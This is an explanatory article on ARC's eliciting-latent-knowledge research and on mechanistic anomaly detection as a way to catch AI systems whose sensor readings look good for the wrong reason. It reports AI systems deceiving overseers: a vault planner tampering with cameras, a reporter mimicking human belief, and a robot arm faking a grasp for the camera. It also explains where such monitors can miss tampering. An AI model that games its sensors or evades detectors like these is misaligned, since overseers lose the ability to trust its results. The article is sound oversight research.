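# How anomaly detection sidesteps translating a model's ontology into human concepts

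## Why is it hard to translate what a model knows into human concepts?

A model that has learned to predict some part of the world may hold information that its ordinary outputs do not show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of the model. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works mainly on alignment theory.

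Much of the difficulty is that a model may not use the same concepts as people. An ontology is the set of concepts and objects that a person or a model uses to represent the world. People divide a room into objects such as doors, cameras and diamonds. A neural network learns whatever internal variables help it predict, and nothing in its training requires those variables to correspond to the objects people recognize. An ontology mismatch occurs when they don't correspond in any simple way. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

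### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a running example of a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

The main part of this system is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. People watch these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast looks best. Many of these sequences are far too intricate for a person to follow, which is also why the system is useful, because it can find defences that no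 human guard would think of.

The weakness of this training is that it scores plans only by their footage. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal gets the same score as one that swaps it for a good fake, because the video looks the same. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a simpler version, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI allows this without being fooled, because its training rewarded footage of a safe diamond, and the photograph produces that as well as a real defence does.

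The owner could install more cameras, some of them pointed at the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a sufficiently capable planner might defeat every sensor at once, and because they think a standing arms race between people and their own security system is a bad position to be in. They would rather use what the predictor already contains. If it correctly predicts the image from a camera that no longer shows the room, something in its computation must track the tampering, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about it. They don't define knowledge formally and rely on informal signs, chiefly that some feature of the computation correlates with the fact in question and that the model predicts better because of it. They also limit themselves to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is gone, which anybody can understand (they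 call this the "narrow" version of ELK).

### Two reporters with the same training score

The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. Developers could train it on cases where a weak AI runs the vault, so that the plans are simple and any tampering is obvious. People would record what happened in each case, and training would adjust the reporter until its answers matched theirs. The developers would hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases also answers correctly in hard ones.

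To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a variable ("is the diamond in the room?", "what is the voltage on this wire?") and each arrow marks a dependence between two variables. Given some observations, one can compute how probable each value of every other node is. The researchers grant that no real network is this tidy, but they want a method that works in the worst case, so it has to work for a tidy predictor too.

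"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters in this setting. The direct translator converts the values the predictor has computed for its own nodes into values for the human's nodes, and reads the answer from those. Of the predictor's values, the human simulator uses only the footage, including the forecast part, and the list of actions, and it computes what a person who saw them would believe. The table gives each reporter's answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

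| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A theft behind an obvious screen | Someone setting up a screen, then a picture of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A theft with undetectable tampering | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

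The reporters differ only in the last row, and that row cannot enter the training data because the people labelling it would get it wrong. On everything else the two have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so the data give no reason for training to arrive at one rather than the other. Any labelling mistakes that do enter the data favour the human simulator, because the labels record what people concluded from the footage, which is what the simulator computes. The simulator reproduces the mistake and scores well, while the direct translator gives the true answer and has a higher loss.

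Better labels only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having a skilled person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the case using their knowledge of the trick. This rules out a reporter that imitates a naive onlooker, but not one that draws the best conclusions anyone could reach with human concepts, because the operator devised the trick with those same concepts. Such a reporter would pass every test but still miss an attack that humans lack the concepts to understand, such as one that corrupts computer memory through unknown physical effects in transistors.

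### A case where translation is easy

The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which is simple to build in some cases. Suppose the predictor has a node for every position (x, y, z), and each node's value is whatever occupies that position. The human has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's node to the value that covers that position.

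This is easy because the predictor already has "diamond" as a possible value of a node, so nobody has to construct the concept, and because R is little more than a floor plan. A slight complication is that a robber's pack moves, so R must first locate it.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) tried to find such a map automatically for an agent that has a goal stated in one ontology and then adopts another. If U assigns a value to each state of the old ontology O₀, and φ maps states of the new ontology O₁ to states of O₀, then U∘φ (first apply φ, then U) assigns a value to each state of O₁, so the agent can keep its goal. To choose φ, de Blanc also introduced a map from O₀ to O₁ and set two criteria. Translating a state into the other ontology, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same forecast as predicting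 directly, and the two models should agree about what the sensors will read.

In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. A simple search was run ten times from random starting points. The best map it found matched each end of the long corridor to the same end of the short one with near-certainty, and divided the middle square about equally between the short corridor's two inner squares. The agent would therefore still walk to the right-hand end, as common sense suggests it should. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

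De Blanc's criterion has a more basic fault, which appears when sensors are tampered with. Suppose the diamond is gone but the sensors make everything look normal. Christiano and colleagues point out that the criterion is best satisfied when φ maps this state to the human state "the diamond is safe", because that reproduces exactly what the human's model leads people to expect. The search would therefore return the human simulator. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) states a version of the requirement for a correct map, limited to linear maps: if λ̂ gives the features of a situation in one ontology and λ gives them in another, then a translation is a linear map Ψ with Ψ∘λ̂ = λ. But the equation has to hold in every situation, and in the situations that matter nobody can supply the correct human description to check it against.

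### How far apart the concepts can be

Ontology identification is the task of finding how a model's picture of the world corresponds to a human's. Researchers discussed it for years before the ARC report, often through a thought experiment about a machine that should make as much diamond as possible. The reference article *ontology identification* covers this example in detail. Diamond seems easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. If programmers had written the machine's world-model themselves and encoded carbon as an object of type 6, they could count the type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours. But suppose the world-model is instead an arbitrary program that has proved good at predicting a webcam's signal. The programmers know what its outputs mean, because these match the signal, but they don't know what anything else in the program means, and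 there is no general rule for using such a program to count diamonds.

A readable model can also stop being readable in the old terms. If the machine replaces a physics of indivisible atoms with one of nuclei and electrons, the type-6 objects that represented carbon disappear. Someone must then decide that "carbon" now means a nucleus with six protons, and whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts. The article predicts that this problem will arise well before any machine discovers new physics, because a system is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner than it learns anything new about what they are made of.

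The standard example of a mismatch is a model that represents atoms and the void, while people think of rigid bodies. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from November 2022, compares two predictors in the same way. A very simple one might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic and assume that they persist. A more complex one might contain a detailed physics in which the diamond is one stable pattern of atoms among many, and its staying put is a complicated consequence of how such patterns behave and reflect light. A translator for the simple predictor can look up the diamond's entry, but a translator for the physical one must recognise the diamond's pattern wherever it is in the room and at whatever angle.

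Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but do not consider it very likely. They suspect it would be one of the milder cases, since scientists are good at working out how small things make up large ones. A model could also describe the world at a higher level than humans do. For example, it might forecast events over decades from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. These principles could still be translated into facts about individuals, but the translation would have to add a level of description that the model had skipped.

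They worried most about a mismatch they called "messy", in which the model's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not be recognisable as concepts at all. The model's rules for reasoning might be inseparable from its beliefs about the world, or it might work directly from a great mass of correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence was modest. They observed in 2021 that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the structure but could not understand much of it. They also thought it plausible that such models mostly use familiar concepts, and said they did not know enough to be confident either way.

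### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Because the direct translator and the human simulator have equal loss on the training data, most people who meet the problem first think of penalising complexity. Training would then minimise the reporter's loss plus a term that grows with the length of its description, so it would favour the simpler reporter. That seems at first to be the direct translator, since it needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it.

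The counterexample depends on how the human simulator and the translator grow in size. The human simulator's size depends on the human's model of the world, which stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator's size depends on the distance between the two ontologies, which has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The rule for translating the answer is fairly short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms. If it represents physical fields, the rule must build up all of those layers to identify a person. Eventually the translator becomes more complex than the human simulator, and the penalty then selects the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each type of question does not avoid this, because the rule for a single concept can be larger than the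 entire human model.

The number of physical layers is limited, so the paper also gives an example that can be specified exactly. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor represents individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they explain what they see by objects that behave in regular ways, such as one that "moves diagonally at speed 1". The human simulator must store these behaviours, while the translator must store the exact arrangement of cells that makes up each object. If the objects grow from five cells to five million, the description of the arrangement grows in proportion, but "moves diagonally at speed 1" stays about as short. Every object is a definite pattern of cells, so the right translation is well defined,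 but the penalty still selects the wrong reporter.

A penalty on computing time works somewhat better, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what is happening, while the simulator has to start from the footage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a hard enough training set would make this advantage decisive, but they could not guarantee that such a set exists. If the conclusions people draw take little computation to reproduce, a large enough predictor again makes translation take more computation than simulation.

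This worst-case reasoning shows that a preference for simple reporters isn't guaranteed to work, but not whether it would fail in any particular network. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for ideas that followed the report, similarly says that for every training strategy so far, ARC could describe a case where it fails, and that such cases may or may not come up in practice.

### When "diamond" drops out

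Another approach is to have people learn the model's concepts instead of translating them. Christiano and colleagues examine a speculative technique called imitative generalization, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the footage. If that change only added knowledge about transistors and left the concepts of "diamond" and "robber" as they were, people could use the improved picture to label cases they couldn't label before.

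However, the search rewards good prediction and does nothing to preserve the node "diamond". In the worst case, the picture that predicts best has no such node. Or it might keep the node's label but change its meaning, which the authors consider just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. A person who had adopted the new picture could predict the camera image very well but would have no way to tell whether the diamond was there.

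They do not regard this as hopeless. They compare it to receiving from aliens the code of a simulation that contains our universe, together with the program that renders it as video. People who could watch the code run might eventually find the parts that correspond to everyday objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone had thought of it. The authors wanted an account of how anyone would recognise the right correspondence for any model they received, but they did not have one. Without it, people would have a model that predicts very well but no trusted way to express a question about a diamond in the model's terms.

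Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022, starts from a trusted set of cases in which people are confident that nothing bad, such as tampering, happened. It then checks whether the model's prediction in a new case is produced by the same internal mechanism as in the trusted cases. If the mechanism is different, the detector raises an alarm. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) emphasises that this doesn't require a complete understanding of the mechanism.

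## How can a detector spot a change of mechanism without naming any part of the model?

When ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, it started from the fact that a diamond normally appears on camera because there is a diamond in the vault. The argument that a program can check for this normal reason without any translation has four premises:

1. People can assemble a trusted set in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault.
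2. When there is tampering, the predictor reaches the same good-looking forecast by a different computation.
3. A program can find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, of why the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases, without attaching a human meaning to any part of that explanation.
4. A program can test whether the explanation also accounts for the forecast in a new case.

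If all four conditions hold, a program can flag tampering even though nobody knows which part of the predictor represents the diamond. The argument is easier to follow if we assume that people can be sure a set is free of tampering and that the parts of an explanation will divide where people want them to, though both assumptions are open to doubt.

### Why tampering should change the computation

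A regularity is a recurring pattern in a model's outputs on the trusted set, here "the diamond appears to stay in place". The pattern is very specific. Millions of pixels together form an image of a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond keeps its position and appearance from frame to frame. A predictor is very unlikely to produce all of this by luck, so something about its weights and inputs must account for it.

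Suppose the predictor simulates physics. Its forecasts then show a steady diamond because the cameras catch light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built something that reflects light in the same way. The original explanation depended on the atoms staying where they were, which is no longer true. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails because light from the diamond no longer reaches them.

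ARC even considers a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. An arrangement of atoms normally lasts because the small disturbances it meets are too weak to dislodge them. Swapping the whole object is an enormous disturbance that leaves the same arrangement only because someone designed it to, so the usual explanation still fails. ARC suspects that a robber cannot steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason, and suggests that if an action did preserve the normal reason, it could reasonably count as not stealing. Examples support this conjecture, but ARC did not offer a proof.

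Systems unrelated to vaults can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. When a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, the model may lack the correct information, or it may have that information and represent the character as ignorant or lying. In his 2023 talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman describes a physical example, a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it were grasping the ball.

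Some true explanations are too general to help. One true explanation of why the predictor shows a steady diamond is that training made its forecasts match reality, where diamonds stay put. But training also made it forecast tampered footage correctly, so this explanation covers both cases equally well. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes a similar problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). If the whole explanation is that an AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond and is good at achieving its goals, it applies both to honestly protecting the diamond and to tampering. Yet explanations can't leave out goals altogether. The only short explanation of why a shop has food on its shelves is that it employs competent people whose job is to put it there. Matolcsi did not know of any rule for how much of an explanation may take this form.

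The explanation therefore has to cover every step from the predictor's inputs to its forecast. An explanation that covered only the step from the finished image to the verdict "this looks safe" would hold whenever the image was good, whether or not there had been tampering.

### What goes in and what comes out

A reporter answers questions about the vault in human terms, while a detector takes the predictor's computation on a new case and returns only "same" or "different", or a number measuring how much of the forecast the usual explanation covers.

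| | Reporter | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| What developers need beforehand | Cases with questions and correct human answers | A trusted set |
| What training or search tries to match | The human answers | The predictor's own forecasts on the trusted set |
| Input for a new case | The predictor's internal state and a question | The predictor's computation |
| Output | An answer such as "the diamond is gone" | "Same" or "different" |

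The important row is the one on what training tries to match. A human simulator can get through training because the reporter is scored by its agreement with human answers. The search for an explanation instead has to account for the forecasts of an existing predictor, and a model of human belief doesn't help with that unless the predictor uses one to make those forecasts. The search may still return a poor explanation, but nothing in it biases the errors towards what an onlooker would think.

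People still decide which cases belong in the trusted set and which pattern in the forecasts needs explaining. Both decisions use the concept of a diamond, but people apply it to the world and to camera images, where they already know what it means. The method avoids the ontology mismatch because nobody has to apply the concept to the predictor's internal variables.

In ARC's general statement of the task, the function f combines a model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. D is the trusted set and x\* is a new input. The task is to determine how much of the difference between f(x\*) and the average of f on D comes from the same sources that make f vary within D. Ordinary anomaly detection instead looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves, but a model might process a very odd input in its usual way or an unremarkable one in a new way.

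A detector could instead look for unusual activations, the values of a network's internal units on a given input. Neyman sees two problems with doing this naively. It treats every direction in the space of activations as equally important, although some affect the output far more than others, and it may miss an anomaly that isn't a linear function of the activations. Neyman's plan is to find the features that cause the model to do well on the trusted set (one might be the product of three activations) and to predict the result for the new case from those features alone, because running the model would give the result without showing what produced it. If the features predict the good result that the model gives, the usual causes are enough to explain it. If they don't, something else produced it, and the detector raises an alarm.

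### Deleting the labels

A toy network shows why the test doesn't depend on understanding the model. Suppose the network first predicts which of three situations will hold, with one node for each: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and a screen hides the theft, or the diamond is gone and nothing hides the theft. It then predicts the image, which shows a diamond in the first two situations and an empty pedestal in the third.

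The people who study this network don't know its design. They examine it only on inputs where they chose the vault's actions themselves and know that no tampering took place. On these inputs, they find that a node they name "diamond safe" switches on and causes the forecast to show a diamond. They also see other nodes, but they don't know what those nodes do, because none of them matter on these inputs.

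This partial understanding is enough for a test. For each step they understand, researchers calculate what should follow from the earlier understood steps and compare it with what the network computes.

| Case | "Diamond safe" | The other two nodes | Image that the understood part implies | Image the network forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | On | Both off | Diamond | Diamond | Same |
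| A theft behind a screen | Off | One on | No diamond | Diamond | Different |

In the theft, the network forecasts a diamond even though the only node known to cause that forecast is off. The humans inspecting the network can therefore tell that something outside the part they understand has affected the image. They don't need to know that it is a node for screens, or even that screens exist.

If "diamond safe" were renamed "node 1" and the notes on what it means were thrown away, the test would give the same results, because no step used the name. The test used only a list of nodes and connections and the rule for computing each node's value from earlier nodes. Human understanding helped to draw up that list, but a program could do so instead by searching for a part of the network that reproduces the forecasts on the trusted set. The detector would then flag a new case if that part failed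 to reproduce the forecast for that case.

The search is hard because a large network has an enormous number of possible parts and nobody has an efficient way to go through them. The toy network is also unrealistic because it has a separate node for tampering. In a real network, the same units might be active with or without tampering, and only the relations between their values might change. ARC therefore looks for a broader kind of explanation than a list of nodes, although it thinks that causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research for testing accounts of how a network works, might also provide a suitable notion of explanation.

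### The same test on two ontologies

The test for a change of mechanism has the same form whether a predictor models the world in terms of objects or particle physics, although the two kinds of predictor would need very different translators.

The object-based predictor might contain an entry for the diamond, a rule that objects stay where they are unless something moves them, and a rule for drawing the image from the entries. The explanation for the steady image is that the diamond's entry persists and the predictor draws it in each frame. If a robber swaps in a fake, the diamond's entry now gives its location as the robber's bag, and the predictor draws a different entry on the pedestal. The next frame looks the same, but the persistence rule no longer explains why it matches the previous one.

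In the physics-based predictor, the explanation is a long series of statistical facts about how patterns of atoms hold together and reflect light, rather than an entry that persists. The swap breaks this series at the point where the pattern should have held together. A program that tests each step against the actual computation would find the break in either predictor without information about which variables make up a diamond.

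The two differ only in the length of the explanation. Training could select a short human simulator instead of a long translator, but there is no similar shortcut that it could select instead of a long explanation. A program may still need a great deal of computing power to find that explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a numerical example. Some scientists live in the Game of Life and see only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%. They suspect that an object travels from A to B and call it a "glider", though they don't know what one looks like. They train a model to predict the sensor readings, and it happens to do this by filling a grid with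 random live cells and simulating the rules.

The simplest explanation of the pattern treats every cell as independent of its neighbours. A and B would then be independent too, so this doesn't account for the extra coincidences. A better explanation adds that a certain arrangement of five live cells sometimes appears by chance on the diagonal, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and that usually nothing blocks it. Under the rules, the arrangement moves one square diagonally every four steps, so it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. The predicted rate of coincidences is therefore about 0.004%, which is less than the observed 0.01% but forty times the rate for independent sensors.

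To test a new case, a program checks whether the five cells appeared and whether their path was clear. If so, the explanation covers the case. It doesn't cover a case where one glider set off A and a different glider set off B at the right time, even though the sensor readings are the same. The scientists could read an explanation this simple and learn that a glider is a pattern of five cells. But the check works without anyone understanding the explanation, and for a network with trillions of parameters, the scientists probably couldn't understand it.

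### Choosing among reasons that nobody has labelled

So far, we have assumed that the predictor shows a safe diamond for only one normal reason. In a real network there may be thousands of such reasons, each responsible for part of the regularity. Tampering may be among them, even if no trusted case involved any, because the predictor may assign it a small probability in those cases. A complete explanation of the regularity would then include tampering, and every tampered case would pass the test. Without labels, nobody can pick out tampering and exclude it from the explanation.

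ARC proposed a procedure that allows for the worst. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N on the trusted set. People choose a small number ε that they are confident is larger than the combined share of all bad reasons. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Consider every set S of reasons (a "sub-explanation") that covers at least 1−ε of the regularity, so that the sum of p_k over S is at least (1−ε)(p₁ + … + p_N). ARC calls such a set "plausibly good".
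2. For a new case in which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of that appearance each plausibly good set explains.
3. Take the smallest of these amounts as the score, and raise an alarm if it is low.

People don't know which reasons are good, so the procedure takes the smallest amount explained by any plausibly good set. If the bad reasons together make up no more than ε, the set of all the good reasons and no others covers at least 1−ε, so it must be one of the plausibly good sets. The score therefore can't be higher than the amount that the good reasons explain. A case that looks good entirely because of tampering gets a score of zero, even though nobody has identified tampering as a reason.

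Suppose there are four reasons and ε = 0.001, so a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.999. The descriptions in the table are for the reader, and the program has only the numbers.

| Reason | Share on the trusted set | Share left if it is dropped | Is 0.999 still covered? | Score of a new case due only to this reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (common, harmless) | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | 1 |
| 2 (common, harmless) | 0.3994 | 0.6006 | No | 1 |
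| 3 (rare, harmless) | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 (tampering) | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Yes | 0 |

Every plausibly good set must include reasons 1 and 2, so cases due to either of them pass. The program can drop reason 3, reason 4, or both, because the common reasons alone cover 0.9994. It therefore correctly flags a case of tampering, but it also flags a rare but harmless case.

If ε is lowered to 0.0003, a plausibly good set must cover 0.9997. The program can still drop tampering but can no longer drop reason 3, so it flags only the tampering. With ε = 0.00005, it can drop nothing, and the tampering passes. The best value lies between the share of tampering and the share of the rarest harmless reason. People know neither share exactly, so they have to choose ε on the high side and accept some false alarms. If tampering were more common on the trusted set than some harmless reason, no ε would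 catch the tampering and still let that harmless reason through.

In this example the procedure just flags any reason whose share is no more than ε. It differs from that rule when several reasons contribute to one forecast. Suppose a larger explanation contains ten rare reasons with a share of 0.0005 each, and all ten contribute equally to a new forecast. With ε = 0.001 the program can drop only two at once, so the score is 0.8 and the program need not raise an alarm.

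In ARC's extreme example of a false alarm, the diamond's steady appearance depends on a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, and ε is one in a billion. If a new forecast relies on just one, the program cannot distinguish it from tampering. ARC considered such errors mild and manageable. One remedy is a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set. Another is to have the AI propose plans that rely on the various reasons for the steady appearance in about their usual proportions. ARC was much more worried about false alarms over harmless new ways of protecting the diamond.

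It had earlier hoped for a simpler rule: take the shortest explanation that covers most of the regularity and assume it leaves out tampering. In the glider article, it judged that this works better than other ways of choosing a reporter by simplicity, but probably not always.

### Why the program must not invent its own reasons

The procedure works only if the program cannot divide up reasons arbitrarily. If it could use any property X to split a reason into "this reason when X holds" and "this reason when X doesn't hold", it could flag every new case.

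The alarm would sound for every new case, even one due to reason 1, the most common and entirely harmless one. Any case has enough incidental features that we can pick ten independent ones, each present in half of the trusted cases whatever the reason at work. Only one trusted case in 1,024 has all ten. We can then split reason 1 into two parts, according to whether a case has all ten features. The part where it does has a share of about 0.0006, so the program can drop that part and still cover 0.9994 of the regularity. The remaining set explains the trusted cases almost perfectly but does not explain the new case, which gets a score of zero.

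Splitting an explanation freely resembles training a classifier to accept the trusted cases and reject the new one, which is always possible and reveals nothing about mechanisms. ARC therefore requires the choice of a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, where the terms are fixed beforehand and each can only be kept or left out.

The glider article considers two ways to rule out free splitting. In the first, the program finds a single explanation of the regularity and then considers only subsets of its steps. If the explanation never mentions X, "this reason when X holds" is not one of those subsets. The second checks which assumptions an argument uses. If an argument assumes X but shows that a glider travels from A to B without relying on X, one could hope to count it as also covering cases where X is false, since every step still holds. Alignment Research Center researchers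 thought both ideas were plausible but had not worked out either for explanations in general.

Neither idea requires a name for any part of the original explanation, but both need it divided in the right places. They leave open how fine the division should be. If the steps are too coarse, one step may cover both tampering and honest protection, and the program can't drop one without the other. Steps that are too fine turn each harmless variation into its own rare reason, as with the billion kinds of object permanence.

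### What ARC has not yet built

The procedure assumes that someone already has an explanation of the regularity. In 2022 ARC said it still needed a precise definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to use them to detect anomalies. It expected finding explanations to be hard and perhaps impossible. But it thought that every other approach to ELK might also fail in the cases where its ideas for finding explanations failed, because ordinary training could not produce a direct translator in those cases even with correct labels.

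ARC's candidate definition of an explanation is a heuristic argument, which treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Consider a small circuit that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inputs in each pair are both 1 with probability 1/4, so if the pairs were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both pairs. An explanation of the circuit would include this repeated input, which would correct the estimate.

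The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives this idea a measurable goal. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to average its outputs on n random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of the output's variance divided by n. The "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets a program estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same time. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, since only a program has to read it. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, the full version requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network.

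The program also has to work "mechanistically", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the program must not assume that the network behaves the same way on unchecked inputs as on checked ones. Suppose the program uses an explanation to estimate that the average output is zero, then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. It may correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs. If the network outputs 1 everywhere, there should be a reason in its structure, and the explanation should include that reason.

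Good explanations could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a failure occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities from about three million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas observing the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The article also sketches how a detector could help in training. One program would judge whether a model's output is catastrophic, and the detector would flag outputs that pass this check for an unusual reason. Training would then penalise the model for both catastrophic and flagged outputs.

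By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had methods that compete with sampling on several problems with random parameters. It had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. A later ARC article, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of networks with random weights and many units per layer without running them, and does so more accurately than sampling. It compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be covered. ARC has since started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve these methods. However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no representation of a diamond and no mechanism that shows one for the wrong reason.

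For trained networks, the explanation has to describe the structure that training adds. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It also explains why ARC plans to record each piece of structure as training creates it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The 2025 article suggests that building the explanation alongside the network could take about as much computation as the training itself.

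Matolcsi doubts that anyone could specify where the search for explanations should stop. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing in the network explains this any further. But if the search can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, the explanation is worthless for safety. A search that rewards deeper explanations might go too far instead. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and the search might use all its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

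Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its approach. It now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system, taking as given only facts about data from outside it. ARC wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that grows during training, so that nobody has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data, while "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it as a fact about the data. Christiano conceded that separating facts about the data from the workings of the model still takes work, and ARC has put little effort into it.

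*Returning to ARC* (2026), which Christiano wrote on becoming ARC's executive director, describes the group's plan as two bets. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its researchers unnecessary at about 10%. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically. Christiano expects this to be the main bottleneck, so ARC has done little recent work on how to use the explanations to separate good causes from bad ones.

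Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's programme. The center's 2026 overview describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while the group works out why models perform well. According to the overview, nobody has yet turned the hope of detecting a good result produced by the wrong mechanism into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

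## How much less does the detector aim for than a full answer?

Even in the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues sought only part of what a model knows. They limited the problem to narrow ELK, which an appendix defines by two conditions on the question. The question must already mean something to the person who asks it, and its right answer must be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" meets both conditions. Under this restriction, the model doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle disputes about definitions, but important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

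Within these limits, the report's problem statement still requires the model to answer questions, and never to give an answer A when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer A′ is better. If the diamond is in a robber's bag, the model should answer "no" to "Is it in the vault?" and "in the bag" to "Where is it?" A detector that returns only "same" or "different" answers neither question, so anomaly detection is a less ambitious goal than narrow ELK.

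The table lists four goals, starting with the most demanding, and what each requires when a robber swaps the diamond for a fake.

| Goal | What the system must deliver | When a robber swaps the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Explain everything the model knows | Every fact the model uses, with new concepts where people lack them | A full account of the theft, including any physics that people don't know |
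| Narrow ELK | Correct answers to unambiguous questions in familiar terms | "The diamond is gone", "It is in the robber's bag" |
| Tell the expected causal history from any alternative | A verdict on whether things came about in the usual way | "Not in the usual way" |
| Detect measurement tampering | An alarm when sensors show a good result that isn't real | An alarm |

The two lower goals differ when a change is harmless. If someone replaces a chair with an identical one, the camera still truthfully shows a chair, so a system that only detects tampering may ignore the switch, but one that recognises the expected history may not. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to recognise the expected history. If tampering always changes the mechanism, as ARC suspects, this will also catch all tampering, but it will raise alarms over harmless changes too.

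### What the answers are for

Christiano and colleagues came close to this lower goal when they explained why they wanted narrow answers. Suppose an AI's plan leads to footage of people who look safe and content. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met these people's needs, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the data might not come from the camera, or the camera might face a moving picture, human-shaped machines, or actors trained to look happy. It could also be recording the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Like the fake diamond, each of these scenes looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way.

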